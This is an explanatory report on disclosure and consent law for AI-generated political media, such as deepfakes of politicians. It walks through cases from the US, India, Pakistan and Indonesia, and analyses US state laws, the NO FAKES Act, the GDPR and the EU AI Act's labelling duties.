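# Disclosure Law for Synthetic Political Media Made With and Without the Subject's Consent

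## What synthetic political media is and what consent means here

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that artificial intelligence (AI) or other digital tools have generated or materially altered. In politics they can make a candidate appear to speak a language the candidate never learned, or place an opponent in a scene that never took place. American campaigns have adopted them quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. Spending on such ads for the 2026 midterm elections had reached $137 million by 11 October, according to the group's release *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the money paid for 220 ads, more than 70% of which carried no notice about AI.

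The true share without a notice is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports an earlier count of 164 ads, which staff found through news reports, by searching for AI disclaimers and by watching for AI visuals themselves. These methods can more easily miss ads without a disclaimer. The count also includes any use of AI, from a generated handshake that replaces stock footage to a candidate's likeness, so it doesn't show how many ads simulate a real person or how many of those people agreed.

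A deepfake is a kind of synthetic media that realistically shows a person, place or event and that a viewer could take for authentic. The word combines "deep learning", a branch of machine learning, with "fake" (Chowdhury, 2020, *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond*). It goes back to a Reddit user with the username "deepfakes" in 2017. Legal definitions differ between the European Union and the United States, and among US states.

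Much synthetic political media is not a deepfake. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York in 2026, released an AI-generated ad in which the Tooth Fairy cannot find enough cash for the children. Solender (2026) includes it among many examples in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. Nobody will mistake the ad for a recording, and it has no depicted person, meaning a person whose face, voice or conduct the media simulates.

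To depict a real person, makers of synthetic media start from recordings of that person. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* cites a US government description of the usual method for faces, in which developers feed hundreds or thousands of images into a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, until it can reproduce the patterns in them. Recordings of past speeches can be enough to imitate a voice. Plenty of pictures and recordings of politicians are public, so the maker of a deepfake seldom needs their help and can easily go ahead without asking.

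Synthetic media can carry two kinds of notice. A label is a visible or audible notice that AI generated or altered the content. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect but viewers normally cannot. It may be a watermark, which is a pattern embedded in the pixels or sound, or metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content. A mark may help a platform sort uploads, but voters learn nothing from it unless a program reads it and displays a label.

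### The depicted person, the publisher and the audience

Every case with a depicted person also involves a publisher and an audience. The publisher is whoever puts the material before the public, whether a campaign, a party, an outside spending group or a private user. The audience is everyone who sees or hears it. A publisher can easily obtain the depicted person's consent without labeling the material to inform the audience.

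In this report, consented media is synthetic media whose depicted person agreed to both its making and its publication. It includes media that people make of themselves. Unconsented media is synthetic media made or published without the depicted person's agreement. The definition of consented media requires both agreements because letting staff build a voice clone for a test does not mean a politician has agreed to a mass telephone campaign.

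Consent also does not determine whether the material is true. A politician can agree to a misleading video, and a hostile video can contain words its target really spoke. Synthetic media can be labelled or unlabelled, with or without the subject's consent, and real cases exist of all four combinations.

| | Audience had notice | Audience had no notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Depicted person agreed** | Imran Khan, 2023; Jennifer Wexton, 2024 | Eric Adams, 2023; Manoj Tiwari, 2020 (on the party's word only) |
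| **Depicted person did not agree** | Abdul El-Sayed, 2026; James Talarico, 2026 (late in the ad) | Joe Biden, 2024; Jon Ossoff, 2026 |

### Agreement without a label

In October 2023, Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, told reporters that the city was making automated phone calls in his voice, in languages he does not speak. The calls promoted city hiring events. The Associated Press (2023) reported that they did not disclose that Adams speaks only English or that AI had generated them. According to the news site StateScoop, the languages were Spanish, Yiddish, Mandarin, Cantonese and Haitian Creole, and Adams defended the calls by saying that AI had arrived and that restricting its abuse was up to lawmakers.

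Mayor Adams clearly consented, since he was both the person depicted and the head of the government that placed the calls. The people who answered the phone had no part in that consent. The calls could mislead them only on a fairly small point, whether the mayor spoke Yiddish or Mandarin, because the job events were real. That might still matter to a voter who warms to a politician for having learned their language.

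The earlier Indian case looks similar but is much less certain. On 7 February 2020, a day before the Delhi assembly elections, two 44-second videos spread on WhatsApp in which Manoj Tiwari, head of the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), attacked the city's government. He spoke English in one and Haryanvi, a dialect of Hindi, in the other, but had recorded neither. According to Vice's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes* (2020), a communications firm called The Ideaz Factory trained a lip-sync algorithm on Tiwari's speeches, hired a dubbing artist to read the Haryanvi script, and laid the new voice and mouth movements over an existing video. The party's Neelkant Bakshi said the videos had gone to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people.

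The videos carried no disclaimer, according to ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried*. A few recipients noticed something odd about the mouth, but when Vice sent the clips to the Indian fact-checking site AltNews, the site could not tell that they were fake.

The accounts of consent are contradictory. Vice reported that the party had vetted and approved the script, and Bakshi at first praised the technology. Three days after the report, Bakshi told ThePrint that the party was a "victim" and that someone had used the technology "without our consent". Neither outlet quotes Tiwari giving consent. A party's approval is some evidence that its local leader consented, but weaker evidence than the leader's own word. The Tiwari videos are often the first example people give of a benign political deepfake, but his consent to them is poorly documented.

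### Agreement with a label

In December 2023, Imran Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, released a speech in an AI imitation of his voice. Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in jail since August. The authorities had barred the party from public rallies and kept him off radio and television, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023). The four-minute speech closed a five-hour online rally. A caption reading "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes" appeared at intervals, according to IBTimes UK's *Imran Khan Deploys AI Clone To Campaign From Behind Bars In Pakistan*.

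The evidence of Khan's consent is indirect but reasonably specific. Azhar Mashwani, an aide to the party chairman, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that Khan had sent a written message from prison, which the party then turned into speech. Mashwani estimated that the voice was 60 to 65 per cent like Khan's and said this was enough to make people believe Khan had delivered the speech. Some listeners apparently believed this despite the caption. A caption doesn't help people who hear only the audio, and the speech ran over archive footage, with Khan's real voice at the start and end. The party continued to use the method, and Fortune (2024) reported an AI-voiced victory speech after the February 2024 election.

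The clearest case of consent is that of Jennifer Wexton, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Virginia, who lost much of her ability to speak to progressive supranuclear palsy, a neurological disease. Her staff sent the company ElevenLabs more than an hour of her old floor speeches and public appearances, and within days the company had built a copy of her earlier voice, according to WBJB's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024). She used it to address the House in July 2024, probably the first speech given there with a cloned voice, according to ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice*.

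The audience knew the voice was AI-generated because Wexton had told them. On 10 July, about two weeks before the speech, the congresswoman released a video introducing it, which Blue Ridge Leader covered in *Wexton shares video debuting new AI Voice Model*. This was looser notice than Khan's caption because the announcement did not accompany her later videos. Someone who saw only a clip of the floor speech would need to have already heard the news.

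### No agreement and no label

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, voters began receiving calls that used a copy of President Joe Biden's voice. The calls told them not to vote, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024). According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024), the calls reached thousands of people, and the political operative Steve Kramer was accused of hiring a magician to make the recording.

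The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which deals with callers who disguise the number they call from (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). The best-known political deepfake in the United States thus led to a heavy federal penalty that was not legally based on Biden's lack of consent or the lack of a label.

A more ordinary example comes from the 2026 midterms. Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned spending group, ran a series of deepfake ads that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, having beauty treatments, to mock his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. Ossoff demanded that the group take the ads down. The ads did not disclose that they used AI, and Solender noted that Georgia law did not require them to.

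### No agreement but a label

In Michigan the same year, a group called Front Line Action ran an ad that placed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, in a fabricated family photograph and in a board game with cards bearing slogans such as "Death to America". The ad included written and spoken notices that AI had created all or part of it, but these did not amount to consent from El-Sayed. The group defended the ad by saying it was based on his public statements and documented reporting.

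An ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, shows why the timing and wording of a label can matter. It depicts the Democrat James Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis and scribbling on a Bible in crayon. Dale Leal (2026) observed in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the label appeared only at the 20-second mark, at the bottom of the screen. Reporters disagree about whether the words in the ad are Talarico's. Dale Leal wrote that the ad quotes his past remarks, while Rogelberg called the monologue fabricated. Walker (2026) wrote in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that it combined real and inaccurate statements. Whichever account is right, Talarico did not agree to the scene, and a label about "certain video content" leaves viewers to guess which parts are real.

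Media made without the subject's consent is often hostile, but it also includes warnings and satire. A 2018 BuzzFeed video made Barack Obama appear to speak the comedian Jordan Peele's words to warn people about deepfakes. Satirists claim the freedom to depict politicians without their consent, as Christopher Kohls did after making a parody video of Kamala Harris. A rule that treats every unconsented deepfake as fraud would cover these videos too.

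### Bans, labelling duties and removal on request

Rules on synthetic political media take three forms. A ban forbids publication, though most US bans apply only for a set number of days before an election. A labelling duty allows publication if the audience is told the media is synthetic. Removal on request allows publication but gives the depicted person a way to have the material taken down.

The first two often come in a single statute. Many state bans have a safe harbour, a clause that lifts the prohibition if the publisher meets a condition, usually labelling the material. Such a ban works in practice as a labelling duty. Ballotpedia counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2026 and found only three whose pre-election bans made no exception for labelled material. By October, Solender reported four states that prohibit certain uses and 27 more that require some form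 of disclosure.

Removal on request is harder to find in a pure form, and the nearest thing in American election law is a court order against further distribution. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared 18 state laws and found that 14 provided for such orders. In New Hampshire only the depicted candidate or election official could apply for one, which leaves that decision to the person whose consent is in question. Hawaii also let prosecutors and organisations that represent deceived voters apply.

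A request to withdraw a synthetic video may fail when no law supports it. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate in Wisconsin, sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over a video in which an AI-generated Cooke welcomes corruption. Van Orden responded by posting an AI-generated duck shouting "cease and desist". In Texas, by contrast, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's campaign withdrew its AI ads about Vikki Goodwin, whose criminal complaint relied on the state's deepfake law, though a spokesperson called the video obvious parody.

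These rules treat consent differently. A ban can make the lack of consent part of the offence, as Minnesota's does. Removal on request accounts for consent indirectly, because a politician who is happy with a video has no reason to complain. A labelling duty exists to inform the audience, and a politician's private consent doesn't do that. Matthew Wright, a computer security researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, thought in 2020 that videos like Tiwari's could be a good use of the technology "as long as there is disclosure". Adams had agreed to his calls, but they carried no disclosure. When a politician has agreed to appear in synthetic media, must the publisher still tell the audience that it is synthetic, and should the law require it?

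## Checking whether the depicted person agreed, and to what

Before asking whether a publisher who has the politician's agreement must still inform the audience, a reviewer should check that the agreement exists. This means establishing four things in order: the person who gave permission had the power to give it, the permission covered this particular video, there is evidence of the permission, and it was still in force on the day of publication. If any of these fails, the video is unconsented media.

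A sample release shows where each check can go wrong. At a photo shoot, a state legislative candidate signs a one-sentence release permitting the campaign "use of likeness" in its materials. Four months later, the campaign's media firm trains a voice clone on the candidate's old speeches and publishes a video in which the candidate promises to close a hospital. The candidate never saw the script. When a reporter asks about consent, the campaign shows them the release.

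### Who can give permission

A living adult should give consent personally. The latest federal bill on the subject, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, would require this. It would give every individual the right to authorise a "digital replica" of their voice or visual likeness, meaning a highly realistic computer-generated representation of an identifiable person in a performance that the person never gave or that someone has materially altered. The version introduced in May accepted a licence signed by an "authorized representative", but the Judiciary Committee's June version dropped those words for living adults, who would have to sign for themselves. People could license the right but not transfer it during their lifetime, so a candidate could not give a party ownership of it.

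Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, is looser. It makes people liable for knowingly publishing someone's likeness or voice, including a simulated voice, without authorisation. But it prescribes no form for the authorisation, and it lets people assign the right to their voice or likeness outright. An agent's spoken permission can be enough if the candidate actually gave the agent that power.

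Campaigns rely on delegated authority, so this check is easy to fail. A manager who may approve leaflets and budgets doesn't automatically have the power to attribute new statements to the candidate. In the sample case the candidate signed, so the release passes this check. If the manager had signed, the reviewer would need to see the instruction authorising the manager to do so.

A party's claim that the depicted person agreed is even weaker evidence, as the BJP's change of story over the Tiwari videos showed. In 2024 the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI-generated video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister of West Bengal, who was 80 and too ill to appear in public, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*. Illness can be a good reason for using a clone, as it was for Wexton, but it also makes it harder for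 outsiders to tell the leader's wishes from the party's. The magazine reported that Indian parties spent an estimated $50 million on "authorized" AI content that election season, but "authorized" may mean only that the party approved.

### Leaders who have died

Indonesia's 2024 campaign produced many viral deepfakes, as Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) describe. One depicted Suharto, the dictator who ruled for 32 years until 1998 and died in 2008. In the video he invites voters to elect representatives from the Golkar party, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Golkar's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted it on Instagram and X. The three-minute video passed 4.7 million views on X, Chen reported for CNN, and Aksa said it was meant to remind people how important their votes were, a purpose Suharto had no part in choosing.

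In 2024, an AI version of M. Karunanidhi, a former leader of the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, gave an eight-minute speech congratulating the author of a book and praising the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, then the state's chief minister. According to an Al Jazeera report preserved in the AI Incident Database, this was the third such appearance in six months. A party spokesman told The Nation (Thailand), in *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease*, that the party wanted AI clips as entertainment to draw crowds. Even if the family approved, Stalin stood to gain from the speech, so his approval would be poor evidence of what his father would have wanted.

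The DMK's main rival answered with an AI audio clip of its own dead leader, J. Jayalalithaa. In the clip, the cloned voice called the state government "corrupt and useless", according to The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024). In 2025 a newer party, led by the actor Vijay, released an AI video in which C. N. Annadurai, the DMK's founder, criticised the DMK and endorsed Vijay. The DMK called it a "cheap tactic", according to NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video*. But a party does not inherit the right to use its founder's likeness, and without a rule that names who holds that right, the DMK's claim to speak through Annadurai is not obviously better than Vijay's.

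American laws and bills pass the right to a dead person's heirs. In Tennessee they hold it for ten years, after which it lapses if it goes two years without commercial use. The NO FAKES Act would also give them ten years, renewable for five years at a time if they showed active, authorised public use, up to 70 years after death. California has a separate law on replicas of dead personalities, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as a companion to the state's law on contracts. The federal bill would not apply in Asia, but under its terms the heirs of Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa would have controlled the 2024 clips without a renewal, while Suharto's would have needed two.

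Heirs can license a right they own, which determines who may sue, but their permission does not mean that a dead leader agreed. A posthumous video is consented media only if the person authorised it while alive, so a reviewer should record the heirs' permission separately from the subject's consent.

### What the permission covered

The words "use of likeness" could describe almost anything a campaign might do with a face. Set against particular uses, they settle very little.

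| Use by the campaign | Does "use of likeness" cover it? | What a specific release would state |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph from the shoot on a leaflet | Yes. The candidate plainly had this in mind | Nothing more |
| A real speech dubbed into Spanish in a cloned voice | Doubtful. The candidate chose the ideas but not the Spanish words | The languages, and who checks the translation |
| A new script in a cloned voice | No. The candidate agreed to be shown, not to say this | The full text |
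| A shorter cut of an approved video | Unclear, since a cut can reverse the meaning | That the candidate approves each final version |
| An approved video sent to a different audience | Unclear. The release names no audience | The channels, places and groups of voters |
| Reuse in a later election | Unclear. The release has no end date | A date |

California has the most developed rule on vague permissions. AB 2602, now section 927 of the California Labor Code, makes a contract clause on digital replicas unenforceable when three conditions are all met. The clause must allow a replica to replace work the person would otherwise have done in person. It must lack a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". The person must have had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a signed or initialled document, nor a union whose collective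 agreement covers replicas. The law applies to new performances fixed since 1 January 2025.

The sample release meets the first two conditions, because the candidate would otherwise have recorded the hospital promise in person and the release describes no uses. However, the Daily Journal article *California enacts new protections against digital replicas* describes an exception under which a vague clause is still valid if the use fits the contract's terms and the character of the recorded performance. The exception would probably cover repairing a mispronounced word in a filmed advertisement, but it would not cover turning a photo shoot into a policy speech.

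The California law might not invalidate the release's vague clause, for two reasons. The clause would stand if a lawyer had properly negotiated the release for the candidate. The law also covers only agreements for "personal or professional services", which suits an actor hired by a campaign but is a poor fit for a candidate's release to his or her own campaign. Even if the law applies, it governs the enforcement of contracts and doesn't itself prohibit the video. It is useful to a reviewer for its specificity test, which anyone can apply even when the statute doesn't cover the agreement.

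The NO FAKES Act would go further by making a licence from a living adult valid only if it is in writing, is signed by that person, describes the intended uses with reasonable specificity and lasts no more than ten years. A vague licence would be invalid even if the person had a lawyer, although these requirements would not apply where a collective bargaining agreement addresses replicas. The sample release would be invalid because it does not describe the intended uses. Labelling the hospital video would not protect the campaign, because the bill rules out any defence based on having disclosed the use of AI. Even with a valid licence, the campaign would still have to label the video, because the bill leaves state laws on election-related replicas in place.

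The bill is not yet law. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports his concern that the bill might cover satire or the AI videos that President Trump shares. The bill exempts satire and parody only when the use is "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and a court would have to decide which uses qualify.

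### What counts as proof

The best evidence is the depicted person's signed approval of the finished video. A signed release with the script attached comes next, but it does not show whether the campaign changed anything afterwards. A public acknowledgement by the person, such as Adams gave for his calls, is also strong, though it may come after publication and cover only the general practice. An account from an aide or a party is weaker. Silence proves nothing, since the person may not have seen the video.

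A campaign can tie an approval to one version of a file by recording the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from its contents. Anyone can later recompute the hash, and a match shows that the file is the one the candidate approved. Compressing a video for upload also changes its hash, so if the hashes differ, someone has to watch and listen to both versions to find out whether anything else changed.

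Federal election law requires candidates for federal office who advertise on television or radio to include a statement that they approved the message. The statement is useful evidence of consent, but a voice clone can read it as easily as any other line. For the same reason, a recorded "yes" is no longer strong evidence by itself, and a reviewer should confirm it with the person through a separate channel.

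Under the NO FAKES Act, a person who found an unauthorised replica online could send the platform a takedown notice. An uploader who had permission could reply that the use was authorised, with a notarised signature and under penalty of perjury. The platform would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the video. If a candidate's former agent and present campaign disagreed over who held the rights, a properly licensed video could be offline for the last two weeks before an election.

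### Withdrawal, unauthorised supporters and mixed clips

Suppose a retired governor lets a campaign clone his or her voice for an endorsement and then changes sides. The campaign will point to the signed licence, and the NO FAKES Act would partly support it, because a replica made under a licence could stay in use, within the licence's terms, after the licence had ended. That rule makes sense for a film, which a studio cannot easily reshoot, but listeners take an endorsement as a statement of what the governor thinks now.

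When the depicted person withdraws consent, it is sensible to judge each publication by the date it went out. Copies the campaign published before the withdrawal had consent, but a new broadcast afterwards does not, even if the contract allows it. The campaign can take down its own posts but cannot recall copies that voters have already forwarded, so a careful release provides for withdrawal in advance. It names the person to notify, sets a deadline in hours for removing the material, and requires the campaign to delete the voice model as well as the video, since staff could otherwise use the model to make another video.

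The sample release has no withdrawal clause. If the candidate objects to the hospital video, the campaign may answer that the permission is still in force. That answer fails because the permission does not cover the video, even if it was never withdrawn. This is a good reason to check scope before withdrawal.

A volunteer who makes a flattering video of a candidate has no authority to consent on the candidate's behalf. The candidate can adopt the video later by reposting it, which is evidence of agreement to that version from that date, but not to the volunteer's next video. The NO FAKES Act would give some protection to those who share such material innocently. It would hold them liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorised, and it would spare a person or campaign that removed the video as soon as practicable after learning that it was.

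Each person in a clip needs a separate check. A candidate who publishes an AI-generated debate with an opponent has agreed only to his or her own depiction. The video as a whole is unconsented media, and it would be odd if the candidate's own consent changed that. A single figure can also combine one person's voice with another's face. Jordan Peele willingly voiced the Obama warning video, but the face was Obama's, and Peele could not consent to its use.

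### Two other kinds of consent

Two areas of law use the word for something else, and a campaign may produce the wrong kind in good faith.

On 8 February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A campaign therefore generally needs prior express consent from the person it is calling before it sends an AI-voiced call to a mobile phone, but it may make up to three non-commercial calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. The ruling did not require callers to disclose that the voice is AI-generated, although older rules require them to identify who is responsible for the call.

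So a campaign can break the law by sending a cloned message to mobile phones without the recipients' permission, even if the candidate agreed to every word. Voters' consent to receive a campaign's calls also does not protect an opponent whose voice the campaign has imitated. The ruling carries less weight since *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not accept the FCC's reading of the Act when they decide lawsuits under it.

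In Europe the confusion comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A recognisable video of a living person is personal data, even if the events in it never happened, and anyone who processes personal data within the law's scope needs a legal basis. Consent is one of six bases. Another is the "legitimate interests" of the publisher or a third party, which the publisher must weigh against the depicted person's rights. Member states can also make exemptions for journalism and artistic expression. A satirist might lawfully publish a deepfake of a minister on grounds like these without the minister's agreement. If a campaign says it "has a legal basis under the GDPR", a reviewer therefore cannot tell whether the person consented until the campaign names the basis. The regulation does not cover the dead, so a European version of the Suharto video would need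 no legal basis for using his image unless national law set its own rule.

If a publisher does rely on GDPR consent, it must be able to show that the person gave it freely, for a specific purpose and with adequate information. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The sample release might meet these requirements for the photographs, but it would not meet them for a voice clone that nobody had mentioned when the candidate signed.

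## When a label is required under the EU AI Act

In an EU country, the campaign would have to label the hospital video even if the candidate had read the script, watched the finished file and signed an approval of both. The duty comes from Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, it has required deployers, meaning people or bodies that use an AI system professionally, to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a deepfake.

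The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the fullest guide to this duty, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, on 20 July 2026. Under the guidelines, a label is required when a deployer uses an AI system for professional purposes, the result is a deepfake, and no law authorises the use for detecting or prosecuting crime, an exception that will rarely apply to a campaign. The duty does not depend on whether the depicted person consented or whether the deployer intended to deceive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably start from them.

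The Act requires a label only for content made or altered with an AI system, so it does not cover some misleading material. For example, it requires no label when an editor splices a politician's recorded words by hand to reverse their meaning, even if the result misleads many viewers.

### Who has to apply the label

A deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the AI system, even if someone else operates the software. A party that tells its agency to clone the leader's voice is therefore a deployer, but a client that orders an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not. Staff who work under the party's instructions are not separate deployers.

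The Act excludes individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. In its Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission confirms that the exclusion covers a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, and it sets no limit on the size of the audience. People lose the exclusion if they regularly earn money from the activity or act on behalf of a professional deployer. A political party can never claim it, because it applies only to natural persons, and a candidate would struggle to describe campaigning as purely personal.

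A body that only passes on other people's content, with no authority over how they used AI, is not a deployer. The Commission encourages such bodies to preserve labels and tell audiences about AI content, but the Act doesn't require it. On this reading, a party could repost a supporter's unlabelled deepfake without breaching Article 50(4), provided it had no part in making it. This gap matters in politics because supporters make much of the material.

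| Situation | Who must label under Article 50(4) |
|---|---|
| A party's staff clone the leader's voice | The party |
| A party instructs an agency to clone the leader's voice | The party |
| A party orders an advertisement and leaves all decisions about AI to the agency | The agency |
| A volunteer makes a deepfake on the party's instructions | The party |
| A supporter makes a deepfake alone, for no money, and posts it | Nobody |
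| A party reposts that supporter's deepfake | Nobody, if the party had no say in making it |

The duty also applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output. The Commission gives the example of posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. Read literally, this could cover the Ossoff beauty-treatment ads if Senate Leadership Fund posted them openly online. A European regulator would have little reason to pursue an American Senate ad, but might well pursue a foreign group that aimed a deepfake at a European election.

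### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) covers image, audio and video content that AI has generated or manipulated. The content must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must be of a kind that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission divides this definition into four parts: resemblance, existence, the kind of subject, and false appearance.

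Resemblance means a high level of similarity, which the deployer judges by comparing the content with its subject. The two need not be identical, so even an imperfect clone, like the clone of Imran Khan's voice, could qualify if it kept the voice's distinctive features.

The Commission reads "existing" to include any person or event that could plausibly exist or could have existed. A campaign that generates a video of a fictional nurse praising the candidate's health policy therefore has to label it, even though the video depicts no real person who could have consented. This goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "existing", and the Court of Justice might read the word more narrowly. The definition also covers people who have died, so a party that published the Suharto video in Europe today would have to label it. Dragons and people who fly unaided fall outside the definition because they have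 no potential to mislead, and the same is probably true of New York's Tooth Fairy ad.

The term "persons" includes a person's voice, behaviour and performances as well as their face. It therefore covers a cloned voice played over archive footage and a fabricated event featuring a real politician.

False appearance is the hardest part to judge. The deployer has to consider the content as a whole, including its message, where it will appear and who is likely to see it. If children, elderly people or people who know little about AI are foreseeably in the audience, it may be enough that the content would fool them, even if it wouldn't fool an average viewer. Small technical changes, such as noise reduction or removing a passer-by from the background, usually don't create a deepfake. The Commission describes the assessment as objective and independent of any intention to deceive, so a campaign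 can't defend itself by showing that it meant no harm.

### Why consent does not change the result

Several of the deepfake examples in the Commission's guidelines would normally involve consent. One is an AI-generated video of a person resembling a politician who gives a speech to an audience. The Commission doesn't say whether the politician agreed, which suggests that consent doesn't affect whether the video is a deepfake. Another is a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating employees on their work and the year's results. This counts as a deepfake even though a company is unlikely to publish such a video against its chief executive's wishes, and the message is friendly and may be entirely accurate. A third example is an audio clip that clones the voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters.

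A campaign would find it hard to argue that a synthetic video of a speech is authentic because the politician has adopted the message. Under the Commission's account of the definition, content is authentic if it is what it purports to be "in terms of its source or creation process", and truthful if it is factually correct. The politician may well be the source of an approved script, but a video that looks like a recording of a speech purports to come from a camera pointed at someone speaking, and no such event took place. An accurate script doesn't help either, because the definition says "authentic or truthful".

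The Commission never states outright that consent is irrelevant. That conclusion is an inference from the wording of the definition and these examples, but a strong one, because a court that rejected it would have to add a condition that the legislature left out.

Content may not be a deepfake if the people who will foreseeably see it don't expect it to be authentic. For example, Jennifer Wexton's cloned voice may not have been a deepfake for colleagues who had seen her introductory video, but could be one for a stranger who came across a clip, although her consent was the same in both cases.

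### Satire, art and fiction

Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's example of satire is a manipulated image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to criticise their policies humorously. The Commission doesn't mention whether the politician gave permission.

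This rule covers only work that is "evidently" satirical, so the people who see the deepfake must be able to recognise it as satire from its style, its setting or their own expectations. Ambiguous content needs the ordinary label. When a deepfake both informs and entertains, the Commission holds that its informative character should always prevail. Ads like those about Ossoff would be a difficult case. The beauty treatments are a joke, but the ads are also about how a campaign reportedly spent its money, and a European regulator could reasonably treat that as information.

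The lighter rule may require only a discreet notice on a mocking image that a politician would never have approved, while a sober speech that the same politician approved word for word needs a prominent one. This difference makes sense if the purpose is to keep viewers from being misled, because obvious mockery is less likely to mislead them, but it would make little sense in a law designed to protect the politician.

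According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a discreet notice can go in the end credits or the exhibition notes. End credits suit a film better than a 30-second clip watched on a phone, which many people will leave before the end. The Commission insists that even evidently satirical work must meet the Act's general requirements on clarity and timing, so a satirist who posts online would be safer keeping a small notice on screen throughout.

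### Form and timing of the label

Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach viewers no later than their first exposure to the content. It must also meet any accessibility rules that apply to the publisher. The European Commission says "clear" means noticeable and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" means easy to tell apart from the surrounding material. A notice in the terms of use or under several layers of menus does not meet these requirements.

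First exposure means each viewer's first exposure to the video. A notice at the start is enough if people watch from the start. If the deployer can foresee that some will join later, it should repeat the notice where possible. Ken Paxton's Talarico ad would fail in Europe because its label came so late. Khan's recurring caption would come closer to complying.

A campaign can't rely on the machine-readable mark in the file to meet its own duty to disclose. Article 50(2) requires the provider, the company that makes the AI system, to ensure that software can detect its output as artificial. Article 50(4) requires the deployer, here the campaign, to inform people, and the Commission specifies that they should be able to perceive the notice without technical tools or any special action. The campaign may use a platform's labelling tool if the result clearly discloses AI origin, but that label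 covers only the copy on that platform, so the same video on the party's website needs its own.

### The exemption for assistive voices

Providers don't have to mark the output of standard editing or of changes that leave the substance of the input intact. The Commission's examples include content that "only transforms authentic human input" through assistive technology that lets people with disabilities communicate, such as custom synthetic voices. The Commission reasons that these tools do not alter the meaning of what the person wanted to say.

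Wexton's floor speech fits this description closely, because her disability had taken her voice and the words were her own. The Khan speech does not fit, because prison is not a disability and the party turned a written message into a speech. For the video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, the former chief minister who was too ill to appear in public, the answer would depend on whether he supplied the words. Without proof that he did, there is no authentic human input to transform. In the same list, the Commission gives realistic speech in a specific person's voice as an example of content that does need marking, so a company that sells one voice-cloning tool to all its customers has to mark the output of those whose use doesn't fit the description.

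The exemption is also narrow because it lifts the provider's marking duty, and the Commission does not repeat it for the deployer's label. However, the Commission says that improving accessibility may be too minor a change to make content a deepfake, depending on how it affects people's perception. A European politician who speaks through a cloned voice could therefore argue that no label is required, but this is uncertain, and a spoken disclosure at the start of each speech would remove the doubt.

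### The Code of Practice

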